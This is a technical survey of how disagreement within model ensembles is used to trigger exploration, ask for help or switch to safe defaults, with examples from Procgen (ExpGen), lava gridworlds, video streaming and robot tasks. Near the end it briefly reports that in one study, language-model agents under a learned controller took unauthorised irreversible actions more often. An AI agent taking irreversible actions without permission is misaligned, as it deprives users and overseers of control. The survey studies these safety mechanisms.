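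Zisselman and colleagues do not state which levels they used to choose k, or how they arrived at k = 1, which lies outside the range they searched. They report scores on new levels when comparing ensemble sizes and settings of the exploration reward, so they may have chosen k on new levels too.

Choosing the best of many settings by their scores inflates the winning score, because that score is partly due to luck. The search covered 48 combinations of ensemble size, k and the parameter for the length of exploration. If all 48 were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would be about 2.2 standard errors above the true average. In Maze, where the standard deviation over ten runs is 0.2, that is about 0.14 points, which is small compared with the gain of 2.7. In games where ExpGen gained 0.2 or 0.3 points, this inflation could explain much of the gain.

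Choosing k for each game also limits the sense in which ExpGen is "zero-shot". The levels are new to the agent, but developers have already tuned how much disagreement triggers exploration in that game. They can do this without retraining any network, because k and the exploration length apply only at test time.

In Heist, ExpGen requires eight matching votes from its ten members. In Keshari's runs of 25 million steps on that game, the average entropy of the policy's actions was 2.46 nats, close to the maximum of 2.71 for 15 actions. With that entropy, no action can have a probability above about 30%. If all ten members gave the same action 30%, eight or more of their votes would match on only about one step in 630. The policies of ExpGen's members must therefore have been much less random, unless its program merges equivalent action codes. Keshari's agents trained without the reward scaling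 that ExpGen's PPO used, which may account for part of the difference.

### Which parts of ExpGen matter in Maze

Zisselman and colleagues examined Maze in more detail, again with ten runs of each agent. One variant takes a random action whenever the ensemble does not agree, instead of switching to the exploration policy.

| Agent | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Ensemble, random action on disagreement | 9.3 | 6.2 |
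| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Taking random actions when the ensemble disagreed gained 0.6 points over PPO, and using the exploration policy instead added another 2.0, so the response to disagreement matters a great deal. The random actions themselves may have contributed nothing. In the LEEP experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, a plain ensemble of four policies that did not respond to disagreement gained about 0.7 points over PPO on new mazes, according to the figures in Rahme's thesis. That comparison is rough because those policies were trained under different conditions. The random-action variant might also have done better with its own value of k, which Zisselman and colleagues do not report tuning.

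ExpGen's score changed little with the size of the ensemble, at 8.02, 8.15, 8.00 and 8.22 for four, six, eight and ten members. The details of the exploration reward also mattered little. Scores stayed between 7.8 and 8.3 for every choice of nearest neighbour from the first to the tenth, although the exploration policy's generalisation gap varied widely. Counting how many pixels differ between two images, instead of measuring how much they differ, gave 8.2 in Maze and 7.4 in Heist, almost the same as the standard reward.

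A simpler design would train one policy to do both jobs. Zisselman and colleagues tried this in Maze with the reward

r = β r_explore + (1 − β) r_game

where r_explore is the exploration reward, r_game is the game's own reward, and β runs from 0.1 to 0.9. They trained each version for 50 million steps with several discount factors. The best one, with β = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, did better than PPO on new mazes but worse than ExpGen, and its scores varied slightly more.

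This best version uses an unusually low discount factor of 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, compared with 99% at the usual 0.999. With such a low discount factor, an agent has little reason to learn a long route to the cheese, so it has less to memorise. It can learn to move on to new squares and to take the cheese when it is close. This may be why it generalised better than PPO, though Zisselman and colleagues did not test the explanation.

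### The missing test of the disagreement signal

None of these experiments tests whether disagreement is a good signal for when to explore. The variant with random actions still uses disagreement to decide when to explore, but replaces the exploration policy's actions with random ones. Testing the signal would require keeping the exploration policy and using it equally often, but at moments unrelated to disagreement.

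One way to test whether the ensemble's votes help decide when to explore would be to record the steps on which ExpGen explores in many mazes, then impose the pattern from one maze on another. The agent would explore for the same share of the time and in bursts of the same length. If it still scored about 8.2, the votes would add nothing to the decision of when to explore, but if it fell back to around 6, they would be essential.

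Random timing might do fairly well in Maze. The exploration policy covers the whole maze in about 70% of levels and steers around the cheese, so the mouse often passes right next to the cheese. Suppose the mouse passes it twice, and the ensemble controls a random half of the steps and always takes the cheese when next to it. The ensemble then has a 75% chance of being in control on at least one pass. The real figure could be lower, because the ensemble would also interrupt the exploration.

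In Jumper, by contrast, timing should matter more because a badly timed move can land the rabbit on a spike. The gain from disagreement may therefore differ between games, and the published scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from disagreement and how much from having an exploration policy at all.

### Eleven networks against one

If each of ExpGen's eleven networks trains for 25 million steps, training takes 275 million steps per game, compared with 25 million for PPO. Each run takes about three hours, so training all eleven networks takes about 33 hours on a graphics processor. At test time, all eleven must also process every screen.

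Zisselman and colleagues reply that the extra steps do not make the comparison unfair, because more training would not help the other methods. They trained IDAAC for 100 million steps on Maze and Jumper, and its score on new levels peaked at around 25 million steps, then stayed flat or fell. They also trained PPO, LEEP and ExpGen for 50 million steps on ten games, with eight runs each, and compared them on new levels.

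| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.78 | 6.78 | 8.33 |
| Heist | 2.54 | 4.42 | 6.91 |
| Jumper | 5.78 | 6.4 | 6.64 |
| Miner | 8.76 | 0.8 | 9.48 |
| Dodgeball | 3.71 | 4.58 | 3.84 |
| Plunder | 7.78 | 4.2 | 6.91 |

Doubling the training left PPO's scores in Maze, Heist and Jumper almost unchanged, which supports the reply. With doubled training, ExpGen's score on new levels in Heist fell from 7.4 to 6.9, although its score on training levels rose slightly. LEEP scored higher than ExpGen in Dodgeball.

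The reply covers only one use of the extra computation. A developer could also train a larger network, which Cobbe and colleagues found in 2019 generalises significantly better on Procgen. Quadrupling the channels in each layer gives a network roughly sixteen times the parameters, and it still trains on the same number of game steps. Zisselman and colleagues did not compare ExpGen with a single network of equal total size, or with an IDAAC ensemble that votes but never explores.

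ExpGen can also use much less computation with a smaller ensemble. With four members it scored 8.02 in Maze, only 0.2 less than with ten. That version needs about 125 million steps of play and five networks instead of eleven.

### Results since 2023

Later work has raised average scores on Procgen with single, larger networks. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, as ExpGen did. They gave the agent the last 16 screens instead of one, used layers that process time as well as space, and doubled the number of channels. They trained the agent with VSOP instead of PPO. VSOP randomly switches off parts of the network so that the agent explores more where it is uncertain.

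Jesson and Jiang's changes raised the average score on new levels from 42% to 64% on a normalised scale, with the same settings in every game. If they used the same scale as Cobbe and colleagues, the comparable score for ExpGen with IDAAC is 58%, with k chosen separately for each game. Jesson and Jiang did not run ExpGen themselves, so differences in code could explain some of the gap. Part of their design did not help PPO, and made it worse in some games. They suspect that PPO does not collect enough new information in training for a larger network to learn from.

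Procgen shows the agent a 64×64 pixel image, in which small objects can be hard to make out. Trumpp and colleagues instead trained PPO agents on images of up to 112×112 pixels and replaced the part of the standard network that grows with image size. At its best resolution and width, the new network scored 28% higher than the standard one at its best. The gains were largest in games where the agent has to see small or distant objects. Exploration addresses a different failure, since an agent that sees a maze perfectly can still have memorised the wrong routes.

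Adding exploration during training has not had the same effect as exploring at test time. *RLeXplore* (2024), a software library for exploration rewards, compares three methods that add such a reward to the game's own. After training on 200 Procgen mazes for 25 million steps, their agents scored 4.1, 5.0 and 5.9. It is unclear whether these are scores on training mazes or new ones, but ExpGen scored higher on both.

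Heist has remained hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2026, Keshari's PPO agents scored 3.00 on new levels after 25 million training steps, still no better than random play. Zisselman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods before ExpGen had done only slightly better than a random walk in Maze and Heist. In their later work on the two games, agents are trained to copy human players, so the scores do not show what reinforcement learning alone can now achieve.

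## When a wrong step cannot be undone: lava levels

ExpGen explores when the members of its ensemble disagree. For a mouse in a maze, this wastes little more than time. On a level with lava, one wrong step ends the episode, so the agent can't use what it learned from the mistake. Kenton, Filos and colleagues studied such levels four years before ExpGen, in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019). They tested whether an ensemble could keep an agent out of the lava on new levels, and whether disagreement among its members could be used to warn a person in time.

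### Lava one step away

Kenton and colleagues' first levels were 5×5 grids with walls, one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching the lava, and 0 if it reached neither within 50 steps. It saw the whole map in one version, but in a harder version it saw only a 3×3 window and uncovered the map as it moved. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching lava as a catastrophe.

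A single DQN agent still walked into lava on new levels, even after training on 1,000 levels. The researchers tried two main remedies. One was an ensemble of nine DQN agents, each started from different random weights, which chose the action with the highest average value estimate. The other was a danger classifier, a separate network trained on a record of every action in training and whether it had ended in lava. At test time the classifier checks the agent's highest-valued action. If it predicts lava, the agent tries the next highest, and if no action passes, the episode ends.

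Both remedies reduced the share of new levels that ended in lava. In one level, a member of the ensemble rated stepping left into the lava highest, but another move had the highest average rating across the nine members. With more than 100 training levels, however, agents that used the classifier solved fewer new levels than plain DQN, possibly because it also blocked safe moves and so ended some episodes early.

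### Lava several steps away

The second test used a simplified CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps to a coin at the right-hand end. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and reduced the number of actions to six, so that training took 10 million steps instead of 256 million. They trained groups of five PPO agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, and combined each group by majority vote or by averaging the networks' outputs. Neither ensemble did clearly better than a single PPO agent, in deaths or in levels solved, apart from a slight gain with 10 training levels.

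The researchers suspect that the timing of the fatal action explains the difference. In the grid, the agent dies one step after its mistake. In CoinRun, it jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later. A danger classifier trained only on the last step before each death would not help either, because once the agent is in the air above the lava, all six actions end in death.

The rewards may also have played a part. In the grid, agents lost 1 point for entering lava and nothing for running out of time. In CoinRun they lost 5 points for either, so apart from discounting, they had no reason to prefer waiting at the edge to a doubtful jump, and voting could not produce a preference that none of them had learned.

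### Calling for help

Since voting did not prevent deaths in CoinRun, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the ensemble could at least predict them, so that the agent could call a person. At every step, the researchers took the five agents' forecasts of their own return and computed

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the mean of the five forecasts, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. The agent calls for help when U crosses a threshold.

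For example, take α = −1 and β = 1, so that a higher U means more danger. If all five members forecast 4, then μ is 4, σ is 0 and U is −4. If four members forecast 5, 5, 5 and 4, and the fifth predicts a death and forecasts −4, μ drops only to 3, but σ rises to 3.5 and U to 0.5.

The agent, which acted on the ensemble's average, played one episode on each of 1,000 new levels. At each step, the researchers checked whether U predicted a death within the next step or within the next ten. For every possible threshold on U, they compared the share of deaths it caught with the share of safe steps it wrongly flagged. With 10 training levels and a one-step window, U predicted deaths better when it included the spread than when it used only the mean. The spread helped less with a ten-step window, and less again when the agents had trained on 25 levels.

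The spread therefore helped most one step before death, when the agent is usually in the air and a person who takes over the controls can do nothing. With a ten-step window, which would often include the take-off, the spread added little.

False alarms are also a problem because deaths are rare. Suppose each of the 1,000 episodes lasts 100 steps and 200 episodes end in lava. Then 200 of the 100,000 steps come just before a death. An alarm that catches 90% of these and goes off on 5% of the other steps gives 180 correct warnings and 4,990 false ones, or about 28 false for each correct one.

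*RESETTLE* (2026), a recovery method for robots, shows how such an alarm can still be useful. It raises the alarm when the actions proposed by the robot's policy disagree. Across the test conditions, this happened in 78% to 100% of failed runs, but also in 9% to 43% of successful ones. If the robot normally succeeds in 90 runs out of 100, the alarm would go off in 8 to 39 of the successful runs and 8 to 10 of the failed ones. The robot responds with a brief correction, looks again and returns to its usual policy, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if the robot called a person.

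Another way to avoid late warnings is to check before the agent starts. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, measure how much an ensemble's value estimates disagree on a small set of data recorded where the robot will work. If the variance is above a threshold, they train the policy further in more varied simulations instead of deploying it.

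### When a try is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows when exploring is the wrong response to doubt. Suppose one of two actions pays 1 per step for ever, the other ends the episode with a loss of L, and the agent can also do nothing, which pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent gives each action an even chance of being the right one, trying is worth

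0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × L = 5 − L/2

This beats doing nothing only if L is below 10.

In the two-switch example from the theory of the epistemic POMDP, an agent that tried the wrong switch could change to the right one and still earn 9. Trying a switch was worth 9.5 − L/2, so it was worthwhile for any loss L below 19. If the wrong choice is irreversible, trying is worth 4.5 less at every L, because half the time the agent also loses the 9 points it would have earned later.

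If the agent believes with probability p that an action is right, trying it beats doing nothing on average when L, the loss from a wrong action, is below 10p/(1 − p). Asking someone who knows the answer is a third option, worth 10 minus the penalty for asking. The table gives the largest loss at which trying beats doing nothing, and the largest penalty at which asking is still worthwhile when the loss is 40.

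| Probability that the action is right | Trying pays if L is below | Highest price worth paying for help, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 90 | 5 |
| 99% | 990 | 0.5 |

The right threshold therefore depends on the size of the loss, which disagreement does not measure. ExpGen uses the same threshold k throughout a game, whether the agent is in an empty corridor or at the edge of a pit. Raising k does not make the agent more careful, because it gives the exploration policy control more often. That policy learns to avoid death only because dying ends its exploration reward, so it is no more cautious when the real loss is larger.

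ExpGen's own CoinRun score does not show how dangerous this is, because with k = 1 the agent never explores in that game.

Much of learning theory assumes this problem away. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if no single mistake is too harmful, and argues that agents in high-stakes settings need a supervisor they can ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can work. Its agent can ask a mentor and apply the answers to similar states. The agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero. The guarantee depends on the agent learning from the answers, which a policy with fixed weights cannot do.

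### Weighting votes by advantage

Zisselman and colleagues warn that an agent should limit its exploration where a wrong action can lead to disaster. They suggest weighting the votes by an ensemble of advantage estimates, but they did not test this.

They give no formula for combining the members' advantage estimates, but averaging them is the simplest choice. Suppose an agent stands at the edge of a lava pit, and six of ten members vote to jump while four vote to wait. Seven members estimate the advantage at +0.5 for jumping and −1.5 for waiting, and the other three estimate −9 and +1. The average is −2.35 for jumping and −0.75 for waiting. A plain vote with k = 6 would make the agent jump, but the average advantage is higher for waiting.

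The gridworld experiment of Kenton and colleagues comes close to testing this idea. It ranked actions by their average value across nine DQN agents, which reduced deaths when the lava was one step away. Ranking by average advantage would give the same order, because an action's advantage is its value minus the state's value, which is the same for every action. In CoinRun, the estimate would have to reflect the danger at take-off, several steps before the landing, and the spread of the PPO agents' value forecasts gave little extra warning that early.

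The proposal also requires new networks, because PPO's value function evaluates states rather than individual actions. It applies only to the ensemble's votes, not to the exploration policy's moves.

Averaging can also hide a danger that only a few members detect. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) instead lets any one member block an action. Its members are networks that predict how a system will move. Before the agent acts, a planner checks the path each member predicts. If any path leaves the safe region, the planner replaces the action with the closest one that keeps every predicted path inside it. The same check could apply to an exploration policy's actions. However, it produces more false alarms than averaging. If each of ten members wrongly flagged 5% of safe actions, independently of the others, about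 40% of safe actions would be blocked.

### Recent tests of exploring, asking and stopping

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent explore until its estimated total cost, for instance from collisions, reaches a budget. A conservative policy then takes over. At each step, the agent estimates the total by adding the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it takes the next action and then switches to the conservative policy. The forecast includes a penalty for disagreement in an ensemble of networks that predict the agent's next state. With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4 and a forecast of 3 before the penalty, the agent keeps exploring if the penalty is 2 and stops if it is 4.

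The same disagreement has the opposite effect in simulation, where the agent earns a bonus for reaching states on which the networks differ. The agent therefore plans to visit unfamiliar places but gives up control sooner in them. On a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres, the method stayed within its budget in training and ended with about twice the reward of the conservative policy. Unlike ExpGen, the method keeps learning and needs a policy that is safe from the start.

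An uncertain agent can also ask for help instead of exploring. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, trained PPO agents on FrozenLake, a grid with holes that end the episode. They ran each network 100 times with random parts switched off, as a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. When the entropy of the averaged action probabilities passed a threshold, the agent asked a language model for its next move. On new 8×8 maps, the same size as the training maps, PPO alone reached the goal on 79%, and no language model improved on that. One with 3 billion parameters lowered the figure to 71%.

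The results were very different when agents trained on 8×8 maps had to cross smaller ones. PPO alone almost never succeeded. With help from a 32-billion-parameter language model, the agent succeeded in 95% of episodes on 4×4 maps and 58% on 7×7 maps. With models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, it almost always failed. In all of these tests, the agent's uncertainty exceeded the threshold at every step, so it always asked for help. The gain therefore came from the capable helper, and the experiment gives no evidence that the agent could tell when it needed help.

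*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, with a penalty for doing so, in 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen. Some methods relied on the confidence of a single network, others detected unfamiliar inputs or asked at random, and none used an ensemble. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random at a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In 10 of the 19, a policy that trained with the expert in the test environment did substantially better than the best practical method, so good timing can matter even though these methods often fail to achieve it.

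An agent can be confident and wrong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a CoinRun agent that learned to run right because the coin was always at the far right wall in its training levels. In the test levels, asking for help when its action probabilities were uncertain always improved its score. But it asked most often when it reached the far right wall, where the coin had been in training.

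Language-model agents that use software tools face similar choices. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told 12 models to quit a task when they lacked confidence. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied the state of a simulated task at 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted type of action from that state: asking the user, searching for information, making a change that can be undone, or making one that cannot. They scored each outcome by success, minus penalties for the interaction and for irreversible actions taken without permission. Always making the irreversible change scored worst and always asking scored second worst, while always searching scored close to the best fixed choice.

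They then trained a controller to choose among the four. When the controller intervened throughout a task, the agent's overall score fell by 0.071. The score rose by 0.034 when the controller handed control back after proposing the same type of action three times in a row. The researchers could not show that the controller did better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often. Unauthorised irreversible actions became more frequent in every test where they reported them.

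## Video streaming: action disagreement against two other warning signals

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three warning signals for detecting when an agent is unsure and should switch to a safe default. The only task was choosing the picture quality of a video stream. Disagreement among policies was the weakest of the three. Tamar later co-wrote the ExpGen paper, which uses the same kind of signal.

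### The streaming task

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several qualities. Before each download, a program on the viewer's device picks the quality of the next chunk. If it picks too high a quality for the connection, playback stalls. Rotman and colleagues used six qualities and a video of 240 chunks, and scored each viewing by

QoE = Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

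where QoE stands for quality of experience, Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n (the data per second of video), Tₙ is the stall it caused, and μ is the penalty per second of stalling. Suppose μ is 4. Three chunks at bitrates 1, 3 and 3 with half a second of stalling score 7 − 2 − 2 = 3, while three chunks at a steady 2 with no stall score 6.

The learned controller was Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning system that Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh published in 2017. The default was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that picks the quality according to how much video the player has buffered.

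The researchers trained and tested Pensieve on six collections of network speeds. Two contained mobile recordings, from Norway and Belgium, and the other four were drawn at random from different probability distributions. Pensieve beat the buffer rule on all six collections when it was trained and tested on the same one, but usually lost when tested on a different one. For example, the versions trained on the Belgian recordings and on one of the artificial sets together lost nine of their ten tests on other collections, and sometimes did worse than choosing the quality at random.

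### Three signals

The input-novelty signal comes from a one-class support vector machine, a standard outlier detector that learns a boundary around most of the training data and labels anything outside it unfamiliar. At each step, it receives the average and spread of the ten latest network speeds, calculated at each of the last five steps (the last 30 for the artificial data). It doesn't use the controller's decisions.

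**Disagreement among policies.** Five copies of Pensieve train on the same data from different random starting weights. The signal is the sum of the KL divergences between each copy's action probabilities and the average probabilities across all five.

**Disagreement among value functions.** Five networks, again with different starting weights, learn to predict the same policy's return. The signal is the sum of their distances from the average prediction. Because only one policy is involved, differences in how policies choose actions cannot cause the networks to disagree.

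Training the novelty detector took under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value function and eight hours for each policy. At test time, each signal took 4 milliseconds or less per decision.

### From disagreement to an alarm

For either ensemble, Rotman and colleagues turn the five outputs into an alarm as follows:

1. Discard the two outputs farthest from the average of all five.
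2. Add up the distances of the other three from their average. Call the result U.
3. Compute the variance of U over the last five steps.
4. Switch to the buffer rule when this variance exceeds a threshold α several times in a row.

If the five forecasts are 4, 10, 11, 12 and 18, the average is 11. Discarding 4 and 18 gives a U of 2, whereas keeping all five would give 16. This protects the alarm from one or two badly trained networks, but it also hides valid warnings from a minority. Suppose three policies are certain of one quality and two are certain of another. The average gives these qualities 60% and 40%, so the two dissenters are farther from it, at 0.92 nats compared with 0.51. The rule discards both, and U is zero because the other three agree. In ExpGen, by contrast, a six-to-four split among ten members fails the vote whenever k is 7 or more.

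Because of step 3, the rule detects changes in disagreement rather than its level. If U alternates between 0 and 2, its variance is about 1. If U is 2 at every step, its variance is zero, so ensemble members that disagree strongly but steadily cause no alarm. The rule could therefore miss network conditions that are unfamiliar in the same way throughout the video. Rotman and colleagues introduced the five-step window and the repeated alarms to avoid switching because of a few noisy measurements. They left the study of other rules to later work.

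### Setting the thresholds fairly

A more sensitive warning signal catches more problems but also interrupts the controller more often when nothing is wrong. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues first fixed the settings for novelty detection, which switches after three unfamiliar readings in a row. They measured its QoE on each training collection, then chose α and the number of repeats for the two ensembles to match that QoE.

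All three protected versions therefore scored the same on familiar networks, above the buffer rule but below unprotected Pensieve because of false alarms. Since false alarms lowered all three scores equally, any difference between the signals on unfamiliar networks reflects how well they detect trouble.

### Results on 30 mismatched pairs

The researchers tested agents from each of the six training collections on the other five, giving 30 pairs. They rescaled each score so that random choice scores 0 and the buffer rule scores 1. All three protected versions had a better minimum, mean and median score than plain Pensieve. The table compares the three versions with each other.

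| Score over the 30 pairs | Novelty | Policy disagreement | Value disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Highest | Lowest, by a wide margin | In between |
| Mean | Highest | Lowest, below random choice | In between |
| Median | About equal to value disagreement | Slightly higher than the others | About equal to novelty |
| Maximum | Below value disagreement | Similar to novelty | Highest |

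Policy disagreement had the best median but the worst mean, so a few very bad pairs must have pulled the mean down. For example, with made-up scores of 1 for 25 pairs and −10 for five, the median would be 1 and the mean −0.83. The rescaling can exaggerate such failures because it divides by the difference between the buffer rule's score and random choice's, so a small difference makes any loss look large. Even so, a safety mechanism is meant to prevent rare disasters, and policy disagreement prevented fewer of them here.

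The choice between novelty detection and value disagreement depends on whether the operator cares more about safety or maximum performance. Novelty detection was safer because it switches away from Pensieve whenever the input looks unfamiliar. Value disagreement had a higher maximum because it sometimes left Pensieve in control on an unfamiliar network where Pensieve did well.

### Equally good policies can differ

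Rotman and colleagues conjecture that policy disagreement did badly because the five policies learned different but similarly good strategies. The policies would then disagree even on familiar networks, and a threshold loose enough to avoid constant false alarms there would miss real problems.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large this effect can be. Suppose each signal follows a bell curve and is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. On familiar networks, value disagreement averages 1 and policy disagreement averages 3. On an unfamiliar network, both average 4. If each alarm is set to go off on 5% of familiar steps, the threshold is 2.6 for value disagreement and 4.6 for policy disagreement. On the unfamiliar network, the value alarm then goes off on 91% of steps and the policy alarm on 26%.

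Policy disagreement also has an upper limit, which for three policies is U = 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3. Value forecasts can differ by any amount, so an unfamiliar input can stand out more.

Rotman and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but work on robots supports its main premise. In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) studied robots that call a human expert when unsure. In a simple navigation task, the demonstrations went around a circle either clockwise or anticlockwise. An ensemble of policies disagreed strongly where the two routes split, although the training data covered that point well. The variance of their actions therefore could not distinguish it from unfamiliar places.

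Lee and colleagues then tested whether such signals predict failure in simulated tasks such as stacking cubes and plugging in a charger. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. Their own signal is a single policy's error on its training objective, computed for the action it has just proposed. On average, it scored 42.7% higher than the variance among five policies and 22.6% higher than ThriftyDAgger, a method that adds a learned estimate of risk to the ensemble. Only the pushing task used two experts with different habits, one trained to turn the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A single motion planner gave the demonstrations for stacking and plugging. The average lead therefore does not show how much of the ensemble's weakness comes from tasks having several equally good solutions, or prove that Pensieve's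 copies differed for that reason.

Part of the problem is using variance. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle at position −1 or +1, and a policy picks each half the time. The variance is 1. An aimless policy, which picks any position between −1 and +1 with equal probability, has a variance of only 1/3. Entropy is correctly higher for the aimless policy. With ten equal bins between −1 and +1, it is ln 10, or 2.3, compared with ln 2, or 0.69, for the policy with two clear choices. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) uses entropy for this reason.

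### Later comparisons of warning signals

Römer and colleagues compared the entropy of one policy's sampled actions with a novelty detector on five robot tasks. They summed each signal over a short window of recent steps and set the thresholds using only successful runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

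| Task | Novelty | Action entropy | Alarm only if both exceed their thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, the action signal did better than the novelty signal, the reverse of the streaming result. An alarm based on novelty alone can't separate new situations the policy can handle from those it can't. An alarm that required both signals caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. An alarm that went off on either signal caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Window length also mattered, since an alarm based on a single step flagged most successful runs.

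Danesh and colleagues also found that action signals had an advantage when they compared ways to hand control to an expert. A single policy's confidence did significantly better than novelty detection in 10 of 19 environments, most clearly in Procgen and a robot-arm suite. They chose each threshold by simulating the handover in training, with a deliberately weakened agent as the novice.

The kind of change also affects which signal works. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine faults, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine. They measured how often each detector scored a faulty step higher than a normal one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Disagreement among networks that predict the lander's next state averaged 0.72 and came fourth. The best detector, at 0.87, also uses an ensemble of such networks, but it compares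 their predictions with what actually happened. Networks that share a mistake can agree with each other, but their predictions will still differ from the next observation. No detector scored above 0.64 when the fault altered the lander's motion only while the main engine fired.

None of these studies compares disagreement among policies with disagreement among value functions for one policy, as Rotman and colleagues did. The newer evidence on value disagreement alone is mixed. *BCPPO* (2026), a method for training agents under a limit on costs, tests disagreement among networks that forecast those costs. The disagreement flagged some risky decisions but did not reliably measure forecasting error or whether the policy was safe. In the safety check they run before deploying a robot, Danesh and colleagues therefore do not rely on random starting weights alone to make the value functions disagree.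 They also train the value functions to make wrong forecasts on data from deliberately altered simulations, which pushes the forecasts apart outside familiar conditions.

### A threshold may not carry over

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured disagreement differently, by giving one robot policy the same instruction in four wordings. They found that scoring a signal by its highest value over a whole run can make it look much better than it is. Successful runs end early while failed runs continue to the time limit, which gives the signal more chances to reach a high value. Scored this way, disagreement between the wordings reached 0.84, where 0.5 is chance, but it fell to 0.48 over the first five decisions of each run.

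In a harder version of the task with 51 failures in 500 runs, the figure for the first five decisions was 0.60. An alarm set to catch 80% of the failures would have gone off in about two thirds of the successful runs. Small changes to the camera image caused four times as much disagreement as rewording, but that disagreement predicted failure no better than chance, so the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to how well it predicts failure.

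Li and colleagues also set a threshold on one group of tasks so that the alarm went off on 10% of decisions. On another group it went off on 39%, because ordinary disagreement there was about twice as high. Even within one group, the alarm makes the robot decide more often in doubtful situations. This changes the mix of situations it meets, so a threshold set without the alarm no longer fits. Rotman and colleagues avoided this second problem by calibrating on the score of the complete system, as did Zisselman and colleagues in their search for k.

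### Why votes could still work in ExpGen

Zisselman and colleagues followed LEEP in using an ensemble of policies to measure uncertainty. They cite the streaming study only for their untested proposal to weight votes by advantage. Three differences between the two settings could explain why votes among policies were good enough for ExpGen.

One explanation is that ExpGen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, whereas Pensieve's alarm had to work on networks of a different kind. The 39% alarm rate that Li and colleagues found supports this indirectly, because it shows how badly a threshold can fit after such a change. However, a shared generator does not make new levels familiar to the policies, since PPO does far worse on new mazes than on its training mazes. The shared generator helps the threshold carry over without making disagreement a better signal.

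Another is that Zisselman and colleagues set k separately for each game, and the best values ranged from 1 to 8, which is more direct evidence. A separate k can allow for how much good policies ordinarily differ in each game, which Rotman and colleagues suspected was a problem in streaming. Rotman and colleagues also set thresholds separately for each training collection, but they chose them to preserve performance on familiar networks. Zisselman and colleagues chose k for the best score, possibly on new levels. An operator who does not know what network comes next cannot do that. Zisselman and colleagues do not report scores with one k for all games, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

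The consequences of a mistake also differ. In Maze, an unnecessary detour wastes steps, which don't affect the score, and a missed alarm loses at most the 10 points for that level. In streaming, a false alarm gives up Pensieve's advantage over the buffer rule, and a missed one can do far more damage because the penalty grows with every second of stalling. ExpGen can therefore tolerate a more sensitive alarm. The chosen values of k fit this explanation fairly well. In Maze and Heist, where nothing kills the player, k is 6 and 8. In CoinRun and Leaper, where a wrong move can be fatal, k is 1, which turns exploration off. BigFish is an exception, with k at 8 although larger fish eat the player.

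The evidence thus suggests that per-game tuning and the low harm of mistakes matter more than any special merit of action votes. ExpGen's scores are weak evidence about the signal, since most of its gain in Maze came from the exploration policy. A direct comparison of signals would have ExpGen explore when several value functions, trained for one PPO policy, disagree. The share of steps spent exploring would stay the same, and the ten policies would still choose the actions on the other steps.

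## When all members agree and are wrong: a robot on a slippery floor

Policies for video streaming may have disagreed when nothing was wrong. The opposite failure is more dangerous, because if every member makes the same mistake, disagreement stays low and no threshold helps. For members that predict a number, a little algebra shows why. Write fᵢ for the prediction of member i, f̄ for the average prediction and y for the true value. Then

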